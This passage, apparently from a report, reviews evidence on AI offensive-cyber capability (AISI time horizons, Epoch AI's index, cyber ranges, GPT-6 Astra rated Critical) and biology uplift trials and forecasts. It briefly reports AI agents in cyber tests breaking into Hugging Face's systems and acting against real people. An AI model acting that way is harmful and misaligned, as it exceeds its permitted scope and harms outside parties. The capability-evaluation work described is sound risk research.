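AISI found that the trend for models released in the year before its post was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months. Forecasts of when attackers will gain a capability should therefore use the trend for the token budget that attackers can afford.

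### Epoch AI's index and the Mythos Preview jump

AISI's time horizons come from a single set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model can develop exploits, which take advantage of software flaws.

The index is a modified version of Epoch AI's general capability index, which treats each score as the result of a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty:

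score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all three together from every available score. Because each benchmark shares some models with others, the fit can put all the models on one scale even if no model has been tested on every benchmark. The fit also needs the correct maximum score for each benchmark. In ExploitGym, only an estimated 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI used 65% as the maximum.

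Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The seven-month lead matches the date error of the better extrapolation above but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's hacking tasks and simulated attacks.

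Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. One from partway through development was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the one that partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference. A single point on a forecaster's trend line may therefore represent a model that was still improving.

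The jump is well established only for exploiting flaws. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code. After Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same credits. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

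#### A break or faster growth

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend could reflect a one-off jump or a faster pace of improvement. If it was a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old pace and stay about seven months ahead of the old trend line. If the pace has increased, their lead should grow.

Later results suggest that progress sped up. CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, requires a model to carry out an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of attempts, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, succeeded in 37%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 59% for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The best score therefore rose by 8 percentage points in the two months after the April jump and by 22 in the next three.

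These scores cover only three models on one benchmark, and because companies release models at irregular intervals, even smooth progress would look like a series of steps. Still, the scores are hard to reconcile with a one-time jump followed by slow growth. They don't show whether growth has settled at a new rate or is still speeding up.

### Simulated attacks on networks

A time horizon is measured on separate tasks, but an attacker has to link many steps together. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break through by itself. The first, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used in their risk model, and it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

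According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, since an equally good later version would still come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. But the later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

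These ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts inside a small network, so it does not have to break in, and the designers have left a route for it to find. As AISI notes, the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Success shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a weak target, but it is poor evidence about attacks on well-defended targets, which are the subject of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

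### How Astra came to be rated Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. At the start of August, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in Astra's programming and hacking ability. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from these tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day.

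Over the next few weeks, OpenAI collected stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only between June and August 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far fewer tokens. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

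The evidence that best fits the Critical threshold came from expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. The threshold refers to "many" such systems and OpenAI described only two, so its rating required some generalisation. But browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily tested software, and a model that can break both can probably break many easier targets.

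OpenAI also paused some of its work, for two reasons. Before the August finding, AI agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it secured its training systems. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements, and restarted the main one on August 28. Because of the August finding, OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls.

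On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model to receive that rating. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, and at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

### Outside tests since the release

Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, 30% on medium ones, compared with 15%, and 39% on hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for models. The Elite results show that such a test can measure capability beyond Critical.

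AISI could not immediately run its own check. In August it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests because agents in one of them had acted against real people. It was not ready to resume most testing until the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), and OpenAI had released Astra by then.

AISI's strongest evidence came on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes its hardest range so far, a simulation of the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. With safeguards off, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

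Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168, while that of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's trend is based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which would cost about $6 at GPT-6.2 Astra's average price per token. Very few attackers would be unable to spend more than that.

Zero Energy is an all-or-nothing test, so Sol's failures do not show how close it came to passing. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

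The range was more realistic than its predecessors but still easier than many real targets. It had automatic protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI turned off one of the built-in Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in. AISI also mistakenly let the models reach internal systems from the start, when they should have had to break in first. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' ability to move through a protected network than of their ability to get into one.

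Even so, it supports OpenAI's rating, because Critical also covers novel attacks on well-defended targets. AISI reported that both Astra models, given only a goal, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, described the change in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

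Zero Energy also shows how hard it is to build a test that models won't soon solve. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last "for a lot longer". Even with a doubling time of 4.7 months, models' horizons would more than double while AISI built a similar range.

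### How much warning forecasters had

The table shows how long before August 6, when OpenAI first could not rule out Critical, each piece of evidence appeared.

| Date | Evidence | Time before August 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of eight months | About nine months |
| February 2026 | AISI shortens its estimate to 4.7 months; OpenAI deploys its first High model | About six months |
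| April 7 | Anthropic releases Mythos Preview to partners | Four months |
| May | AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are above both trends | About three months |
| June 11 | Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of trend | Eight weeks |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates High | Less than six weeks |

AISI made its February estimate internally, so the public may have had less notice than the table suggests. In practice, OpenAI's High threshold gave the company about six months' warning before Critical.

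The trends gave good reason to expect large gains soon, but forecasters could not use them to predict when a model would become Critical. They would have needed to know which time horizon corresponds to the Critical threshold, and nobody had established that. AISI's tasks are self-contained and take an expert at most 12 hours, while the Critical threshold concerns well-defended real systems. AISI had warned in May that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

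OpenAI's most recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a misleading basis for predicting Astra. It succeeded in 27% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, slightly below the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview three months earlier. Someone who followed only OpenAI's models would have had less reason to expect Astra than someone who also followed Anthropic's.

The only evidence specific enough to act on came from testing Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had four weeks between those tests and the release, and only because it delayed the model.

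## Controlled trials of human uplift

Capability tests are a weaker guide to misuse in biology than in hacking, because they leave out the person who would do the laboratory work. To study that person's role, researchers run uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to an AI model. The largest laboratory trial found no significant gain for novices who used models from mid-2025. A trial of on-screen tasks, using models of the same generation, found a large gain. Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with models from 2026.

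### What a trial adds to a capability test

The result of an uplift trial, unlike that of a capability test, depends on whether beginners think to ask the model for help, describe the problem well, spot mistakes in its replies and can carry out its advice. The trial compares their results with those of similar people who use other resources instead. If half of beginners can learn a technique from online videos, even a model that teaches it perfectly can only double the success rate.

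Nobody can learn a technique for the first time twice, once with AI and once without. Researchers therefore assign people to two groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average in ability, motivation and experience. The difference between their results estimates the effect of having the model:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Some researchers report the ratio of the two rates instead, which can change how large an effect seems. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per hundred people.

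### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the laboratory trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

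The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. These included o3, which had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

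Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) as the main outcome.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 0.025 |

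The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05.

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. But the researchers tested several tasks, analysed them in two ways and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so one P-value of 0.025 is only moderate evidence. Excluding people with poor attendance can also bias a comparison if AI affected who kept coming, but this is probably a small problem here because the exclusions removed 12 people from one group and 13 from the other.

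The AI group also got further in the tasks that people did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their statistical model gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people to progress. The results for the steps overlap, because a person who gets far in a task also counts at every earlier step. Still, people who are nearly finished after eight weeks may need only a little more time, and in Righetti's risk model most would-be attackers give up within months.

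Because so few people completed the central tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single model that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but they estimated a probability of about 86% that it helped. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

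### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

Only nine people completed the three central tasks. If two more members of the AI group had done so, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

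A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and recruited enough people for 90% power. The tasks were much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling.

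The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect a decrease in the success rate as well as an increase, and the 0.84 is for 80% power. The table applies the formula to several possible effects.

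| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% (1.42 times) | About 1,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (double) | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (triple) | About 100 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% (as observed for growing cells) | About 200 |

Active Site would have needed about 640 people to detect a doubling reliably, more than four times as many as it recruited. Even with the one-sided test it used, which looks only for benefit and so needs fewer people, the trial would have needed about 250 per group. Rare outcomes require large trials because most participants fail with or without help, so their results show little about the difference. Measuring intermediate steps, which more people complete, is one way to learn more from the same number of participants.

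The trial does count against very large effects. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group. Righetti proposed a threshold for laboratory skill of a 10-point gain on a demanding virology task, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of it. The comparison is rough, because he had science graduates in mind and most of these participants were still students.

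The 6.6% figure is also not an estimate of how many novices could make a dangerous virus with the internet alone. Some of the trial's conditions made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete the whole process. Other conditions made success harder, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help and had only eight weeks.

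### Wrong advice and missing skill

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the unwritten skills that scientists learn through practice. Some of the participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

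A later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), points to a different problem. The researchers, from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before joining them. Choosing only requires reading sequences, so a good model should be able to do it. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

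In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method of joining them. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

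Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This finding is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not measure that uplift. People who get the right advice from a model may still face obstacles that better advice cannot remove.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill people usually pick up from a mentor. The low completion rate for all three central tasks is evidence against it, because it shows that most novices could not combine several basic skills in eight weeks, even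 though they could learn them.

How well people used the models may also matter. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the quickest way to show what is wrong with unhealthy cells. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. It is therefore doubtful that more use alone would have changed the result, though more skilful use might have.

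### The on-screen trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Its main result was that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. However, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is clear under either reading.

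On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores.

The trial was much smaller than this precision suggests. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, worked on the longer tasks, usually one each, with random assignment to AI or no AI. Because the ten answered so many questions, their average is fairly precise, but ten people provide only weak evidence about novices in general.

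The two trials seem to conflict. Both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot be the reason. The difference in tasks explains more of the apparent conflict. When the task is to answer a question, the model can supply the full answer and the novice need only copy it. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so many participants would have done better to copy more. In a laboratory, a novice with a correct answer still has to do the work without contaminating the cells or losing the sample.

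The alternatives to AI also differed. The written questions were hard to answer by searching the internet, while anyone learning to grow cells could find good videos. Because 55% of the internet group succeeded at that task, AI could not have quadrupled the success rate.

One result from Zhang and colleagues does not fit a simple contrast between on-screen and laboratory tasks. On a long virology design task, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given participants, but not the models, the scientific paper that described the underlying method. They suspect that AI had less to add because participants had to read the right literature rather than find it. Some models also refused to help with this task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. The result is therefore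 weak evidence in either direction, but it suggests that uplift depends partly on the quality of the other guidance available.

### Earlier and smaller trials

An early trial, run by RAND in 2024, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64) and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

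OpenAI ran a larger study of GPT-4 in the same period, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's. They also assessed written plans, so they could not have detected an improvement in practical skill.

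*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that did test practical skill. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. The staff also helped participants who were stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

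Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argue that people vary too much and that it is more useful to record in detail where AI helps and where it fails. In an early version of their study, for example, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Detailed records helped explain the Active Site result, but they cannot show how often an attack would succeed, which is needed for a risk model. A company that never specifies what result would count as uplift can also interpret almost any outcome as reassuring.

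### Companies' own trials

AI companies mostly test uplift by having people write plans, which takes days instead of months. According to Gupta and colleagues, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it in Anthropic's 2025 trials, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that company trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

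In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

The protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The model clearly improved the quality of the protocols, but even the best one had two critical failures, so none would have worked end to end. The improvement still matters because an expert could correct two mistakes more easily than seven.

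Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols by itself, which averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists therefore added little or nothing to the model's own performance, much like the novices in the on-screen trial.

Trials with groups this small don't reliably measure progress from one model to the next. In an earlier trial, ten people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group that used the newer Opus 4.6. The difference could be explained either by the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, or by the fact that different people took part.

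In its other trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten biologists to write catastrophic scenarios, but it did not report a control group working without the model. It reported none for the tabletop exercises with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 either. The exercises Anthropic has published for its newest models are larger but provide weaker evidence of what the model contributed.

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to make the comparison more formal by deciding in advance who would count as a non-expert, which kinds of attack to include and what would count as a meaningful gain. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. One group had the model from the start, another planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second, and a third never had it.

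The researchers confirmed a meaningful gain only for radiological attacks, although graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's in other areas too. An impressive answer therefore doesn't prove uplift, because people without the model may do nearly as well. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time.

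Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial therefore measured how much Beam's release added to the help available from Kimi K3, rather than the total gain over a search engine. It involved no laboratory work, and Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

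### Novices or experts

Most of these trials recruited novices, partly because company thresholds such as CB-1 refer to people with basic training. Researchers disagree about whether novices are the right people to test.

The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. The United States has very roughly 1,500 residents for every person with a doctorate in biology. If experts and novices were equally likely to attempt an attack, an expert would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for experts to carry out as many attacks as everyone else. A small uplift for novices could therefore add more risk than a large one for experts. But the two groups may not be equally likely to try, and Righetti's risk model assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are more likely to.

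Critics reply that novices will be the last to benefit. Someone with training knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and can carry out a good one. By the time a trial shows that novices succeed, people with partial expertise may have been using the same model abilities for a year or more. Past attacks also suggest that trained people are a serious concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher was behind the 2001 anthrax letters.

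Some evidence suggests that people with more training get more uplift from AI. The experts in OpenAI's early study gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, though neither gain was statistically significant. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells. But everyone in that trial was nearly a beginner, so it could not properly test whether training increases uplift.

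The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a trial. Trials with experts should give earlier warning of what AI can do for a capable attacker, while trials with novices are better for estimating how many more people could become capable attackers. People between these groups, such as biology graduates with a year or two of laboratory work, may be the most important to study, because they far outnumber virologists and already have many of the manual skills that the novices lacked.

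No one seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with experts, or with this middle group. In a post for METR, Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, explains why such trials are harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ so much in experience that two small groups may be unequal by chance. It is also less obvious what counts as success in novel research, and work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight.

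A crossover trial would reduce the last problem. Each expert would do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and half would start with AI. Researchers could then compare each expert's performance with and without AI. If experts' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs only about a fifth as many people as one with separate groups. However, experts who use AI first may remember what they learned from the model, which would improve their performance on the second task.

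### Trials and release schedules

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable amount to develop, with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Labour was a greater obstacle than money, as four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Much of that time went into designing and piloting the tasks, so a repeat should be quicker. Adding another model for participants to use would also cost little.

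The time a trial takes is a harder problem to solve. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the laboratory work alone in this trial took eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and by then Anthropic had followed Opus 4 with versions 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6.

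Righetti therefore proposes a regular series of trials, perhaps every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies run on each model. If each trial took eight months from first session to publication, the latest published result would describe models between eight and fourteen months old. Publishing within three months of the first session would reduce that to between three and nine months. Either way, a company could not use these trials to decide whether to release a model it has just finished.

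Trials could still help developers interpret scores on quicker tests. Mid-2025 models scored as high as 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test but did not detectably help novices complete the three central tasks. If a second trial found a clear gain from models scoring near 60%, developers would have a rough idea of the score at which practical uplift begins. A single trial cannot provide that estimate, and the relationship between scores and uplift might not hold for models with different strengths.

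Righetti adds that waiting for a trial is acceptable only if the company can reverse its decision. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. Safeguards also take months to build, so he argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

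## Expert and superforecaster predictions

If safeguards have to be ready before a trial shows that they are needed, someone has to predict the trial's results. Researchers have asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters for such predictions. AI models matched top virologists on a difficult test more than five years earlier than most respondents to one survey expected. In another survey, most respondents greatly overestimated how much AI models would help beginners in the laboratory.

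### How researchers collect and score forecasts

A forecasting survey asks people for the probability of an event, or for a number such as the share of participants who will complete a task. Researchers usually report the median so that a few extreme answers do not distort the result.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average over all questions of

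(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On *ForecastBench* (2024), a set of forecasting questions for people and AI models, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The superforecasters' advantage is modest, because these scores are equivalent to missing by 31 percentage points on every question instead of 35.

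When the answer is a number, forecasters give a best guess and a range. Scoring rules reward a range for being narrow as well as for containing the answer, because a range from 0% to 100% would always contain the correct percentage but give no information.

No scoring rule does much to show who forecasts catastrophes well, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of a type of epidemic each year, and another gives 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic are 97% likely if the first forecaster is right and 86% likely if the second is, so such a decade is only weak evidence for the first. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to give ten-to-one evidence for the first. Researchers therefore have to judge forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner.

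A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens first, such as an epidemic in 2028 if AI models pass a certain test by early 2026. It links a disaster to a sign that people can watch for, but it does not isolate the effect of that sign. If models pass the test early, they are probably also better than expected at many other things, and a careful forecaster will take that into account.

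### The 2025 survey on biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, calls the study the largest of its kind. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no conditions and then under 13 scenarios for what AI models could do by early 2026. The table gives some of the experts' median answers.

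| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| AI enables 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans and helps non-experts obtain the DNA | 2.3% |

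The fivefold rise in the second row drew the most attention. Superforecasters reacted less to that condition, raising their forecast from 0.38% to 0.7%, but more to the combination in the last row, for which they forecast 3%.

The experts' median risk was slightly lower for an AI model that let half of all non-experts make a live virus than for one with a high test score, even though the first would be far more alarming. With 46 respondents, this inconsistency may be noise, but it suggests that the medians are too rough to rank the scenarios. They do show that the experts thought AI could raise the risk several times over.

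The first two rows also limit how likely the experts can have thought the test result was. For any event *A*, consistent probabilities must satisfy:

P(epidemic) = P(*A*) × P(epidemic if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(epidemic if not *A*)

Because the last term cannot be negative, someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given *A* at 1.5% can give *A* a probability of at most 20%. Group medians need not match any one person's views, but the respondents did think an early pass was unlikely. Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected the virology result after 2030.

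TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. By April, SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 matched a team of top-performing virologists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another of the listed abilities.

Part of this error was about how capable existing models were. The virology test was not yet public, and TIME reported that respondents did not know SecureBio was running it on AI models, so they had to guess current performance as well as the rate of improvement. Still, predicting a result after 2030 when it came in 2025 is a large error.

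Once models had met the condition, the experts could either accept a risk of about 1.5% or decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. TIME reported plans to survey the same people again. A later survey from the same institute allows a rough check. It asked a different sample almost the same question, and its median in the second half of 2025 was again 0.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced stronger biological safeguards by then, which may explain part of the gap between 1.5% and 0.3%. But forecasters seem to raise their estimates less when a condition comes true than they say they would when it is hypothetical.

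### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

In the later survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their predictions. The main question was how many people in each trial group would complete all three central tasks.

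| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

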